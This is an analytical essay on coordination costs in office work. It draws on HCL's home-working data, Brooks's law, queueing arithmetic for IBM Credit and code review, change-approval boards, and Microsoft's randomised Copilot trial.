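The J-curve can be tested if its defenders say when the gains should appear and companies record their investment. A company could log the hours its staff spend on training, data and redesign, as it already logs hours on a client's project. Researchers could then follow many such companies for seven years, the longest interval that Brynjolfsson and Hitt used, and compare them with similar companies that adopted the same technology without that effort. If the heavy investors stopped increasing their investment and, some years later, still had no higher recorded output per hour than the others, the hidden assets would be worth nothing and the J-curve would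 be wrong for that technology. It would be wrong in a different way if the companies that had only bought the equipment did just as well. In national statistics, once intangible investment stops growing faster than the rest of the economy, economists can no longer use it to explain why measured growth stays low.

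## An IT company sent home in 2020: longer hours, more meetings, no more output

Companies rarely know how much of their staff's time goes on the work itself and how much on arranging it with colleagues. HCL Technologies, an Indian IT services company with more than 150,000 employees, has better data than most because its software logs what people do on their computers. Each person also gets a monthly score against a target. In March 2020 the company abruptly sent everyone home because of the pandemic. Staff kept the same jobs, clients and targets, but no longer worked beside their colleagues.

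Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2022), in *Work from Home & Productivity*, used the company's records to study what happened after employees were sent home. Nobody received a tool that made them faster. The work stayed the same but became harder to coordinate, so the case gives some idea of how much coordination matters.

### Hours and output

The records cover 10,384 people in research and development from April 2019 to August 2020. For each job, a supervisor picks the best measure of output, such as finished pieces of code or reports, and sets a monthly goal. Work that fails the company's or the client's standards does not count. Each person's score is the percentage of the goal achieved, and HCL did not change the goals when people started working from home. A program called Sapience measures working time by counting the minutes a person actively uses a work application, plus any meetings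 in the calendar.

Logged time rose from 5.1 hours per working day to 7.0. The average score was 100.8% of target in the office and 100.3% at home. After allowing for differences between employees and client teams and for trends over time, Gibbs and colleagues estimate that staff worked 1.6 to 2.1 hours longer a day and that output per hour fell by 8 to 19%. In an earlier draft, they estimated that hours rose by about 30% and productivity fell by about 20%.

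The range is wide mainly because the estimates use two different measures of working time. The 19% relies on Sapience, which logged only about five hours of an eight-hour office day. The software missed conversations at people's desks but counted the calls that replaced them at home, so some of the extra time may be work that had previously gone unrecorded. The 8% relies on a Microsoft tool that measures how long people are at work, including short breaks. Gibbs and colleagues think unrecorded conversations explain little of the extra time, because the time between starting and finishing work also grew, from 7.6 hours a day to 9.2.

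The 19% fall could also be too small. It is a change in the average of individual ratios, and a few people with hardly any logged hours have enormous ratios. Using logarithms, which makes the result less sensitive to such cases, gives a fall of 25 to 28%. The estimate least likely to result from how hours were logged is a fall of about 8%.

The flat output is weaker evidence than it looks because at least half of all monthly scores were exactly 100, which suggests that many people worked until they met the goal and then stopped. If so, anything that lengthened the day would increase hours but not output. People with nowhere to go during a lockdown might have spread the same work over more of the day. Gibbs and colleagues reject this explanation because people with more time for work should have produced more, but the goals gave them little reason to. Their commuting data are better evidence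 against it, since employees who had saved a long commute did not add significantly more hours than those who had saved a short one.

HCL's revenue and workforce both grew by more than 5% in 2020, and its profit margins rose. The staff were on salaries, so HCL paid nothing extra for their longer days. Output per worker was roughly unchanged, so a national statistician who divided output by contractual hours would have missed the fall in output per hour.

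### Where the extra hours went

HCL ran the Microsoft tool on 914 of the employees for 10 weeks before the move and 24 weeks after it. These are the weekly averages per person.

| | Office | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Hours at work | 44.7 | 49.0 |
| Hours outside normal working time | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Hours in meetings and calls | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Hours in uninterrupted blocks of two hours or more | 34.5 | 32.7 |
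| Calls on Teams, Microsoft's meeting software | 0.4 | 21.5 |
| One-to-one meetings with the manager | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Colleagues contacted in the past 28 days | 18.9 | 23.4 |

Meetings took more time but stayed at about 23% of the week. They account for 0.9 of the 4.3 extra hours, and for a little over a quarter of the increase in estimates that allow for trends. Even if all the extra meeting time was wasted, it would not explain most of the longer week.

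Much of the extra working time was fragmented. In the office, meetings and long uninterrupted blocks accounted for almost the whole week. At home, they left about five hours, which people worked in short stretches between calls. However, the tool probably missed most interruptions in the office, where colleagues could interrupt in person, since nobody works a 45-hour week without a single broken hour.

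Gibbs and colleagues also estimate that people dealt with 7.6 fewer colleagues than they would have if the earlier trend, a rise of 0.8 a week, had continued. The raw average still rose, and the estimated loss would be smaller if the trend would have faded anyway.

The strongest evidence that coordination mattered is that employees who had dealt with many colleagues before the move lengthened their week by 6.0 hours, while those who had dealt with few lengthened it by 3.5. Lost concentration explains little of the fall in output per hour. During home working, 1% more uninterrupted time went with about 0.07% more output per hour, so losing 5 to 8% of that time would lower output per hour by well under 1%. This estimate comes from noisy weekly data and may be too low, but the effect would have to be more than ten times stronger to account for the whole fall.

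### Why coordination grows with numbers and distance

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, gave the standard account of why extra people can slow a project down. Twice as many cotton pickers pick twice as much because they don't need to talk to each other, but programmers have to fit their pieces together. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each person has n − 1 colleagues and multiplying by n counts every pair twice.

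Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends 15 minutes of it with each colleague.

| Team size | Pairs | Hours each person spends coordinating | Hours the team has left for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1.0 | 195 |
| 10 | 45 | 2.25 | 378 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 12.25 | 1,388 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 24.75 | 1,525 |

Each newcomer adds less than the one before, and the team's output peaks at 1,620 hours with about 80 people, then falls with every addition. Distance makes each conversation longer. If a scheduled call takes 20 minutes where a word across the desk took 15, each member of the five-person team loses 20 minutes a week, and each member of the fifty-person team loses four hours. HCL's records fit this loosely. Only five client teams became significantly more productive at home, and four of them were in the smaller half, but most small teams became less productive too.

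A sensible firm doesn't have 50 people all coordinate with one another, which would involve 1,225 pairs. Ten teams of five, with one leader each, need only 145 pairs, 100 inside the teams and 45 between the leaders. However, a question from one team to another has to go through two leaders, who may be busy.

Under Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later. In Brooks's example, three programmers have four months to finish a 12 person-month job. The first of four equal stages takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain, so the manager adds two people, and one of the experienced programmers spends a month training them.

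After three months, seven person-months of work are left, which five people can finish in another 1.4 months. The project would end after 4.4 months, compared with five if the manager had hired nobody, so training alone does not account for Brooks's law. Brooks gets back to five months by adding the extra work of dividing three people's tasks among five and testing for longer, which would have to come to three person-months. He does not estimate that extra work in the example, and he introduced the law with the words "oversimplifying outrageously".

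### How finely to divide the work

Firms accept coordination costs because specialists are better at their jobs. Becker and Murphy (1994, first published 1992) modelled this trade-off in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*. They thought the cost of combining specialists usually limits specialisation more than the size of the market, which was the limit Adam Smith had proposed. Most paediatricians, for instance, do not specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to take the child to several doctors.

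In the model every task is necessary, and a team of n people splits the tasks equally. Net output per member is

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where B is what each member produces, which rises with team size because each person has fewer tasks to master, H is general knowledge, and C is the cost of coordination per member, which also rises with team size. The best size is the one at which another member would add as much to C as to B. Growing knowledge makes specialists more valuable, so the best team gets larger.

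An example with invented numbers shows what this implies for meetings. Let B, the output per person in a team of n, be 10 times the square root of n, and let C, the output each person loses to coordination, equal n. A person working alone produces a net 9. Net output per person is highest in a team of 25, where each member produces 50 and loses 25 to coordination. Now suppose a better tool halves the output lost to coordination in a team of any given size. The best team size rises to 100, where each member produces 100 and loses 50, so net output per person doubles from 25 to 50. Coordination still takes half of what each person produces, and the amount lost per person has also doubled.

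High coordination costs can thus mean either that a firm is dividing its work well or that it has grown too big. With the original costs, a team of 49 would net only 21 per head, and complaints about its meetings would be justified. Becker and Murphy assume that teams are the efficient size, which they consider a good approximation in competitive markets. Anyone who believes that approvals and meetings are holding back large firms has to reject that assumption, at least for those firms.

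### Do bigger teams produce less?

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tested Brooks's idea on 201 open-source projects from GitHub, with teams of between two and 1,711 people. Doubling a team was associated with 22 to 30% less output per member, but the doubled team would still produce 40 to 56% more in total. The result therefore supports the idea that coordination costs rise with team size, but not the claim that extra people set a project back. Part of the decline may not come from coordination, because the researchers counted anyone who had contributed code within 42 weeks as a member, and big projects may attract more people who contribute once and leave.

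Other researchers have found the opposite. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), a review, describes a study of GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors in which output grew faster than team size. Gote and colleagues show that choices about which projects to include and what to control for can produce such conflicting results. In their own data, team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in productivity. When they also accounted for how many colleagues' code people edited and how much of their editing was on other people's code, they could explain nearly half. People who edited code from more colleagues tended to be more productive, but teams that spent more of their effort on other people's code tended to be less productive.

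A randomised experiment avoids the problem that successful projects attract members. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) recruited people online and randomly assigned them to 47 teams of one to 32 people. Each team had an hour to map the damage from a typhoon in the Philippines using 1,567 tweets. Although people in teams put in less effort than people working alone, teams of 32 did better than 32 people working separately because they collaborated more. There were only four teams of that size, and an hour among strangers with no managers differs greatly from work in a company. But the experiment shows that a group can gain more from collaboration than it loses from reduced effort, even on a task that newcomers can learn in minutes.

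### How much of the week goes on meetings

The most quoted figure on office time comes from Microsoft. According to Axios' *Here's why you can't get any work done* (2023), people spend 57% of their time in Microsoft 365 applications on meetings, email and chat. That is not 57% of the working week. No Jitter, a trade publication, pointed out that the figure leaves out every other program people use, from sales databases to in-house software, and does not seem to account for people who type a document during a meeting.

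Surveys of programmers give much lower numbers. In *Time Warp* (2025), developers reported spending about 12% of their week on communication and meetings, 11% on coding, 9% on debugging and 5% on reviewing colleagues' code. According to *Knowledge Activation* (2026), the respondents were 484 Microsoft developers who would ideally have spent 20% of the week coding. That paper also cites research that puts coding at more than 60% of working time, because it counts debugging and reworking old code as coding.

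HCL's 23% is the best of these figures for estimating how much a firm could gain by cutting meetings and calls. Software recorded it at a large company, and it covers the whole working week, though not email. The formula for a step that becomes instant gives a rough ceiling. If HCL abolished all its meetings and calls without harming the work, output per hour would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.23), or 1.3. At the programmers' 12%, the factor would be 1.14. Either gain would be large, but limited because most of the week goes on other work.

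The ceiling can be too high or too low, because a share of time is not a share of output. A one-hour meeting may save months of work by stopping a team from building something nobody wants, and abolishing it would make the firm poorer. But a meeting can delay work by far more than the hours spent in it if ten people cannot start until it has taken place. Logged hours also leave out the time work spends waiting for approval, as it did at IBM's credit office and does in software review. Meeting hours, which Microsoft counted in its trial of the AI assistant Copilot (*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025)), show how people spend their time but do not measure what the firm gets for it.

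Meetings also train people, and HCL's employees may have lost some of that training when they worked from home. One-to-one and coaching meetings with managers became rarer, although those estimates are only weakly significant. Employees who were newer to the company fell slightly short of their targets at home, while those with longer service kept meeting them. If the newcomers learned less in 2020, part of the harm to their productivity would come after the records end.

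### The pandemic, and a randomised trial

Everybody at HCL went home in the same month, so there was no comparison group. India also closed its schools that month. Employees without children worked 1.4 hours a day longer than before, and those with children added about 18 minutes more than that. Hours also jumped at once instead of following the rate of infection. Remote work therefore looks like a better explanation than illness or childcare, but its effect is much harder to separate from the strain of living through a lockdown. Not every group of workers reacted as HCL's did. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) reports that developers divided their time much as they had in the office and spent less of it in meetings.

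*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports an experiment with a proper comparison group at Trip.com, a large Chinese travel company. It ran from August 2021 to January 2022 and covered 1,612 engineers, marketing staff and accountants. People born on odd-numbered dates could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, and the others came in all week. Hybrid work cut resignations by a third, from 7.2% to 4.8%. The two groups did not differ in their performance reviews over the next two years or in the number of lines of code their engineers wrote. Managers had expected hybrid work to lower productivity by 2.6%, but afterwards they thought it had raised productivity by 1.0%.

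The Trip.com result is strong evidence against the view that any loss of face-to-face time damages output. It conflicts with the HCL result less than it appears to, because Trip.com's staff worked from home much less. They still met in the office three days a week, and those allowed to work from home used only about half of their home days. Bloom and colleagues do not know whether their result would extend to people who are at home nearly all the time.

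The two companies also measured different things. Trip.com measured what each person achieved, and HCL's output per person hardly changed either. HCL's loss was in output per hour, which none of Trip.com's performance measures captures. Some Trip.com employees said they ran errands during the day and caught up in the evening. The test on lines of code could rule out an effect of 10% or more, but not one of 5%. And when half a team is at home on a Wednesday, the other half has to meet by video too, so any harm from that would affect both groups and not show up in the comparison.

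### Companies that cancelled meetings

If meetings hold firms back, firms that cut them should produce more. *The Surprising Impact of Meeting-Free Days* (Malik, Laker and colleagues, 2022) studied companies that had banned meetings on some days of the week. There were 76 of them, each with more than 1,000 employees, according to Daisley (2022) in *5 ways meeting-free days transform the workplace experience*. Nearly half introduced two meeting-free days a week, which cut their meetings by 40%, and 7% abolished meetings altogether. According to a getAbstract summary, the main result was a 71% rise in productivity.

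That number cannot be output per hour in the usual sense. If meetings take 23% of the week, cutting them by 40% frees about 9% of the week and raises the time available for other work by 12%. Abolishing them would raise it by 30%. The article starts from the claim that knowledge workers spend more than 85% of their time in meetings, nearly four times what HCL's software recorded. The researchers assessed productivity with pulse surveys (short, frequent staff questionnaires) and interviewed managers and HR directors. The companies had chosen to cut meetings, and people who have just won back two days of their week are likely to feel productive. A comparison with similar companies that kept their meetings would have helped, as would a record of what each group delivered.

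Zapier, a software company, cancelled its meetings for a week and then asked staff whether they had achieved their goals and would want to do it again. One reader of Newport's *What Happened When Zapier Cancelled Meetings for a Week?* objected that people judge their own productivity badly. A week is also too short for the drawbacks to appear, since a decision left unmade may not hold anyone up until the following month.

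HCL already had most of what a better trial needs: fixed targets, a count of finished work that meets the client's standards, and a log of hours. It would also have to randomly choose which teams gave up some meetings, set goals high enough that people could not reach 100% and stop, and follow whole client accounts for about a year. If the teams with fewer meetings delivered more per hour and their clients noticed no difference, that would be good evidence that the meetings had lowered productivity.

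## IBM's credit office and software review: hours of work, days of waiting

The best-known story about waiting time in office work concerns IBM Credit, which financed customers' purchases from IBM. Michael Hammer, a former computer science professor, and James Champy, who ran a consulting firm, told the story in *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), a best-seller that urged companies to scrap their procedures and design new ones.

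### Ninety minutes of work in six days

A financing request at IBM's credit office passed through a series of specialists. One checked the customer's creditworthiness, another drew up the loan agreement, another set the price, and the request waited in a queue at each stage. According to Hammer and Champy, this took six days on average, long enough for a customer to borrow elsewhere. Two managers then walked a request through the offices, asking each specialist to handle it immediately, and found that the work took 90 minutes.

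IBM Credit first tried a smaller fix, a control desk to which every department returned the form so that salespeople could check on their deals. Salespeople got their answers, but the extra trips made the wait longer. The company then redesigned the process so that one generalist handled each request, using a computer system that supplied the data and some guidance, and passed only the hardest cases to a small group of specialists. Loch (1998), in *Operations Management and Reengineering*, reports that the average wait fell from seven days to four hours.

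Six eight-hour days contain 48 working hours, so the 90 minutes of work was about 3% of the total. If every specialist had worked twice as fast, the customer would have had an answer after 47 hours and 15 minutes. If the work had taken no time, the answer would have come after 46 hours and 30 minutes. This is Amdahl's law with a very small p, and it is why Hammer and Champy thought giving the specialists better computers would have wasted money.

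They also report that output per worker rose a hundredfold, which is hard to believe. Loch is "at a loss to explain" the figure without heavy automation. If a request took 90 minutes of labour before the redesign, it would have taken 54 seconds afterwards. The old staff may have spent most of their day on something other than requests, but in that case the redesign was not the only thing that changed. Vaughan (2020) also argues in *IBM Credit Revisited* that other factors probably contributed to the improvement.

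Both men sold this kind of redesign for a living, and they chose the example. Hammer had published similar examples in *Reengineering Work* (1990), where one insurer estimates that staff worked for 17 minutes on an application that spent 22 days in process. At another insurer, Mutual Benefit Life, an application could go through 30 steps, five departments and 19 people, and typically took between 5 and 25 days. After the company gave each application to one case manager, the average fell to between two and five days. The quickest took four hours, so most applications still spent most of their time waiting.

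Most companies that tried to copy these cases were disappointed. Hammer and Champy's "unscientific estimate", quoted on Quotewise, was that 50 to 70% of organisations did not get the dramatic results they had intended. Pruijt (1998), in *Multiple personalities*, treats this as their own estimate of the failure rate, though a company could miss a dramatic target and still gain something. *Revisiting Reengineering*, in strategy+business, cites studies from the early 1990s in which 70% or more of these projects made things worse. It describes how redesign often became a search for people to dismiss, for which Hammer and Champy later apologised. IBM Credit therefore shows how much waiting an office can contain, but not what a typical company gets by trying to remove it.

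### Why a busy reviewer has a long queue

People who are nearly always busy have long queues in front of them even when they keep up with the work. Suppose that requests arrive at random for one reviewer, who takes them in order and needs an unpredictable time for each. If the reviewer can finish C requests a day and A arrive, the average time from arrival to finish, in days, is

T = 1 / (C − A)

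as long as A is smaller than C. The formula follows from Little's law. A new request finds on average N others ahead of it, including the one the reviewer is working on. Each takes 1/C days, and then the new request needs its own review, so T = (N + 1)/C. (This counts the review in progress as if it had just begun, which is right on average when the time already spent gives no hint of the time remaining.) By Little's law N = A × T. Putting that into the first equation gives T = (AT + 1)/C, and solving for T gives the formula.

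For a reviewer who can finish 10 requests a day, the results are as follows.

| Arriving per day | Reviewer busy | Average time from arrival to finish | Average number in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| 12 | all the time | no limit | no limit |

The review takes a tenth of a day in every row, and the rest is waiting. Going from 8 arrivals a day to 9.5 adds 19% to the work but makes requests take four times as long, because the reviewer can't save idle time for later. If few requests come in on Monday, the reviewer runs out of work, and the spare hour doesn't help when fifteen arrive on Tuesday. At 12 arrivals a day, the reviewer falls two further behind every day. After 20 working days, 40 requests are waiting, and a new one takes four days to reach the front.

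The formula also casts doubt on the calculation about IBM Credit's specialists, which assumed that faster work would leave the waiting time unchanged. That is correct if requests were waiting for the internal post, or for somebody to empty a tray once a day. But if they were waiting because the specialists were busy, faster work would also have shortened the queues. By the formula, 90 minutes of work takes 48 hours when everybody in the chain is 97% busy. If the specialists doubled their speed, they would be 48% busy and a request would take about an hour and a half.

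The same improvement could therefore have saved 45 minutes or nearly six days, depending on why the requests were waiting, and Hammer and Champy do not give the evidence needed to tell which. The control desk offers some support for their account, since a few extra trips between offices lengthened the wait.

Loch simulated an office of this kind. Three jobs arrive every four hours, and each needs four tasks. A task usually takes about an hour, but roughly one in forty runs into a problem and takes nearly nine. Each job contains 4.8 hours of work on average, and specialists who each do one task are busy 90% of the time.

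| Arrangement | Average time to finish a job |
|---|---|
| Specialists in a row | 110.6 hours |
| Specialists in a row, problem tasks last | 49.2 hours |
| Generalists, with a specialist for problem jobs | 17.8 hours |
| Generalists only | 13.1 hours |
| Generalists only, problem tasks last | 5.2 hours |

People work at the same speed in every row. Generalists do better because none of them sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. The simple formula gives 48 hours for the first row, and the rest of the 110.6 hours comes mostly from the rare long tasks, which hold up everything behind them. Doing the easy tasks first cuts the time by more than half, without retraining or a new computer system. Loch suggests that some companies would do better to make only that change.

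The simulated office also finishes three jobs every four hours under all five arrangements, because that is how many arrive. Even the best arrangement therefore produces no extra output unless faster answers bring in more business or the waiting itself was creating work, such as chasing lost forms.

Generalists have drawbacks that Hammer and Champy passed over. They need broader skills and higher pay, and the firm loses more when they leave. Volvo repeatedly tried to widen the jobs on its assembly lines, and Loch calls those experiments consistent failures. The gain from generalists also shrinks when the work is regular, because few tasks delay the others. Becker and Murphy described this trade-off between specialists' skill and the cost of combining their work.

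### A tenfold delay for every layer

Programmers submit their work in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. In code review, a colleague reads the change, asks questions or requests corrections, and eventually approves it for merging. Reading a small change may take minutes, but the author first has to wait for the reviewer to start.

In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, a blog post from March 2026, Avery Pennarun, the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, proposes that each layer of approval multiplies the time a job takes by ten. This is elapsed time, nearly all of it spent waiting.

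| What has to happen | Elapsed time |
|---|---|
| Write a simple bug fix | 30 minutes |
| Have a colleague review the code | 5 hours |
| Have a team of architects approve a design document first | 50 hours, about a week |
| Get the work onto another team's calendar | 500 hours, about 12 weeks |

The next step would take two and a half years. Pennarun writes that executives above a medium-sized team face such delays, which are common even at Tailscale, a fairly small company, when its chief executive wants to take a product in a new direction. Pennarun learned the rule from someone else decades ago and has never heard a theoretical basis for it. The rule rests on one experienced manager's impression, with no count of the cases that did not fit.

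The queue formula can produce a factor of ten. If a review takes 30 minutes and the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, the change comes back after five hours. It comes back after two and a half hours if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and after ten hours at 95%. A factor of ten is therefore roughly what to expect from a colleague who is busy but just about keeping up. Many colleagues are in that position, which may be why the rule seems true so often.

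But delays from separate queues add up rather than multiply. Three colleagues who review in turn and take five hours each need 15 hours in total, compared with 500 under Pennarun's rule. To get his ladder, each layer must be ten times slower than the one below. Higher layers probably are slower, because a few senior people serve many teams and often decide only in meetings. A board that meets once a week adds an average wait of two and a half working days even if its agenda is empty. But the factor need not be ten, and the last step of the ladder is hardly an approval at all, because a team that can't start for 12 weeks has other work that somebody considers more important.

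Pennarun expects AI to make little difference to these delays. If Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes the fix in three minutes instead of 30, the five hours shrink by 27 minutes, or 9%, assuming developers submit no more changes than before. If they submit more, the reviewer's queue gets longer. When the reviewer who can finish 10 changes a day receives 20% more than the usual eight, the wait for each change rises from half a day to two and a half days. At 25% more, the backlog grows without limit. Far bigger increases are now common, and the load on reviewers did rise at one software company that set out to double its output with AI.

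Some open-source projects, where anyone may propose code changes, have already reached that state. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) reports that one of them, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. A backlog like that also creates work, because the shared code keeps changing while a proposed change waits. Eventually the proposed change no longer fits, and somebody has to redo or abandon it. The formula leaves out this extra work, so it is too optimistic about an overloaded reviewer.

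### Do approval boards prevent failures?

In many large organisations, a colleague's review is not enough to release a software change. A senior manager or a change advisory board, usually a committee of managers and specialists from outside the team, must also approve it. In *Accelerate*, a 2018 book based on the DORA programme's surveys of software staff, Forsgren, Humble and Kim found that teams that needed this outside approval delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures. Their changes failed just as often as other teams' changes. The researchers concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

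The finding on speed is easy to accept, since a change cannot go live while it waits for a committee. The finding on failures is weaker. A company that has just had a bad outage is more likely to set up a board, and so is a bank whose old systems break easily. If boards are most common where changes are riskiest, an average failure rate might mean that the boards work. A fair test would compare similar changes in the same company, only some of which went to the board.

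Boards could plausibly do harm, though. If every release needs a committee's approval, teams release their changes in bigger batches. When a big batch fails, more users notice and it is harder to find the change responsible. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that the programme's 2019 data supported a path from heavy approval to bigger batches to more failures. It warns of a vicious circle in which managers respond to an outage by adding another approval.

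Britain's financial regulator studied records of about a million changes. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) reports that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes, and that at some firms they rejected none in 2019. According to sysdesign-wiki's summary of the same study, firms that made smaller and more frequent releases had a higher success rate.

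An approval rate above 90% could mean that the boards approved changes with little scrutiny, or that people prepared their changes carefully because they knew a board would review them. Either way, if a board rejects one change in ten and each change waits three days, changes wait a total of 30 days for every rejection, and the firm does not know whether the rejected change would have failed.

### What review is for

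Firms have good reasons to add checks as they grow. Pennarun argues that a mistake costs more when more customers depend on the product, until the average new feature loses more through its bugs than it earns. Suppose a change has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $50,000, and a reviewer would catch half of such errors. The review is worth $500, which easily pays for an hour of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour. For a spelling correction with one chance in 10,000 of causing the same outage, the review is worth $2.50, or about a minute and a half of the reviewer's time.

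Review also spreads knowledge, so a colleague who has read a change can repair it when its author is on holiday. Ronacher writes that more and more people say they no longer know what is in their own code, and takes this as a sign that something has gone badly wrong. Losing that knowledge would slow repairs months later, and a study that counts merged changes over a few weeks will not measure that delay.

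The third purpose is accountability. Regulators commonly require segregation of duties, which means that someone other than the author must approve a change, so that nobody can push through a fraudulent one alone. Ronacher thinks AI makes this more important, because a machine cannot take responsibility and a person therefore has to understand what it wrote. A reviewer with 40 changes waiting can approve them without understanding them, as Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts reviewers will do under pressure.

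A second layer of checking may add little to any of these. Pennarun draws on W. Edwards Deming, who popularised new ideas about quality among Japanese carmakers. If one inspector catches 90% of defects, two should let only 1% through. But the first relaxes because there is a second, and the second assumes the first has done the job. If each then catches only 70%, 9% of defects get past both, hardly better than the 10% one careful inspector would miss, and the product has waited in two queues.

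### Shorter queues

The simplest remedy is to remove a layer of approval, which also removes its queue. DORA recommends that a teammate review each change during development and record the approval in the team's own software. This satisfies segregation of duties without a committee. The board could then focus on coordinating teams and on the few decisions that need senior people. Changes still queue for peer review, however, and AI lengthens that queue first.

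Reviewing only a sample of changes shortens the wait a great deal. If 12 changes a day arrive for a reviewer who can finish 10, and half of them go through without review, the remaining six each clear review in a quarter of a day. The firm has to choose which half to review, and DORA advises companies to identify the risky changes early and give those the extra scrutiny. Hammer had a similar idea for purchasing in 1990, asking what would happen if a manager reviewed only requisitions above $500. One manufacturer went further and let departments order inexpensive items from approved suppliers on a bank card, because its purchasing process often cost more than the goods. It compared the card records with its accounts at the end of each month. Some improper purchases will get through, but Hammer and Champy advised tolerating limited abuse where control costs more.

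Smaller batches shorten review queues less reliably than their advocates suggest. The reviewer who finishes 10 changes in an eight-hour day spends 48 minutes on each. If developers submit the same eight changes in halves, as they finish them, and each half takes 24 minutes to review, the reviewer can finish 20 a day. Sixteen arrive, and the average time to get through review, including waiting, falls from half a day to a quarter. But if switching between changes adds just under three minutes to every review, capacity drops to 18 a day and the average returns to half a day. The stronger argument for small changes is that they are safer to release and easier to repair.

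A project can also limit what comes in. Ronacher describes one, Pi, that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust, and sometimes stops accepting any pull requests for a while. This keeps the queue short but presumably turns away some good work. A company that has just paid for coding agents will not want to limit work this way.

Building a check into the work can remove the need for a separate review. In the early 1980s more than 500 people handled Ford's accounts payable in North America. They spent most of their time on cases where the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice disagreed. Ford abolished the invoice and had a clerk at the loading dock look up each order on a computer and accept the goods only if they matched it. Where Ford introduced this system, it cut accounts payable staff by 75%. In software, Pennarun gives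 the example of the formatting tool that comes with the programming language Go. The tool lays out code in one standard way, so reviewers no longer argue about spacing. Pennarun thinks a reviewer's real job is to make each kind of comment unnecessary in future.

A company that drops its reviews before it has such checks will ship more faults, as Pennarun also warns. Toyota did without a separate inspection stage because any worker who saw a defect could press a button and stop the line. American carmakers installed the same buttons, but their workers did not press them because they were afraid of losing their jobs.

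## Microsoft's Copilot trial in 66 firms: less time on email, the same work otherwise

Most offices coordinate their work through email and meetings. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook (email), Teams (video meetings) and Word (documents). It summarises long email chains, drafts replies and writes up what people said in a meeting. If coordination holds large firms back, a tool that does some of the coordinating ought to help.

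Microsoft tested Copilot in a randomised trial, which Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe, Nicole Immorlica and Christopher Stanton describe in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 office workers, and a lottery gave about half of them access to Copilot for six months. Microsoft employed three of the four researchers and its marketing team recruited the firms, but the researchers had full discretion over the results.

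Each firm could buy at most 300 licences, enough for a small fraction of its staff. The typical participant therefore had only one close colleague with access.

The researchers measured time using logs from Microsoft's programs rather than asking people how much they had saved. The logs show when somebody opens an email, joins a call or edits a document, but not the contents. An email session begins when a person opens a message and ends once they have gone 15 minutes without opening another. Before the trial, participants spent 11.7 hours a week on email by this measure, and 5.2 hours in Teams meetings.

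### Being offered the tool and using it

One in ten people who received Copilot never opened it, and the average recipient used it in 41% of the weeks. Usage ranged from 6% of weeks at the lowest firm to 75% at the highest. A person's employer predicted their usage about twice as well as their previous email, meeting and document habits did, possibly because some firms trained their staff or had managers who were keener on Copilot.

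A firm deciding whether to buy licences needs to know the average time saved per licence, including unused ones. Researchers call this the intent-to-treat effect and estimate it by comparing everyone who won the lottery with everyone who lost. A person who plans to use the tool wants to know the time saved among users. Researchers estimate this by using the lottery as an instrument, as in the trials of coding assistants. They divide the effect of the offer by the increase it caused in the share of people using the tool.

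The latest version of the paper, from November 2025, reports the second half of the trial. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* reports that people offered Copilot spent 1.4 fewer hours a week on email, a cut of 12%. Among users the saving was two hours, or 17%. Every 100 people offered the tool saved 140 hours a week between them, which is two hours per extra user if the offer created 70 extra users. Dillon and colleagues count 80% of the people offered Copilot as users, so about 10% of the comparison group must have been using it too. Some of them had obtained licences despite losing the lottery.

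Earlier versions gave different figures.

| Version | Workers | Email hours saved per person offered | Email hours saved per user | Implied rise in the share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 6,000 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 47 points |
| May 2025 | 7,137 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 36 points |
| November 2025 | 7,137 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 70 points |

The saving per person offered Copilot hardly changed, so the large changes in the saving per user come from who counts as a user. In the May version, users were people who opened Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Someone who opened it one week in three counted as a non-user, and any time that person saved was attributed to the regular users. The estimate of 3.6 hours per user is therefore probably too high. The estimate of 1.4 hours per person offered Copilot does not depend on how users are defined, and it is the better guide to what a firm got for its money.

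### Emails, meetings and documents

In the May version, people with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as before, so they did the same email work in less time. Nearly a quarter of the saving came outside regular working hours. In the November version, Dillon and colleagues estimated that each user worked about 22 minutes less a week outside those hours. That time went to the workers and did not raise the firm's output.

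Colleagues waited almost as long for replies. Before the trial, emails took 16.4 hours on average to get a reply. Workers who were offered Copilot replied about 11 minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. As in IBM's credit office, the tool mainly reduced working time, while most of the delay was waiting.

Regular users also gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", which the researchers define as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day with no email. HCL's staff had lost uninterrupted time when they switched to working from home, so this looks like a real benefit. But the measure shows only that a person was not using email, so a long lunch would count as much as work on a difficult report.

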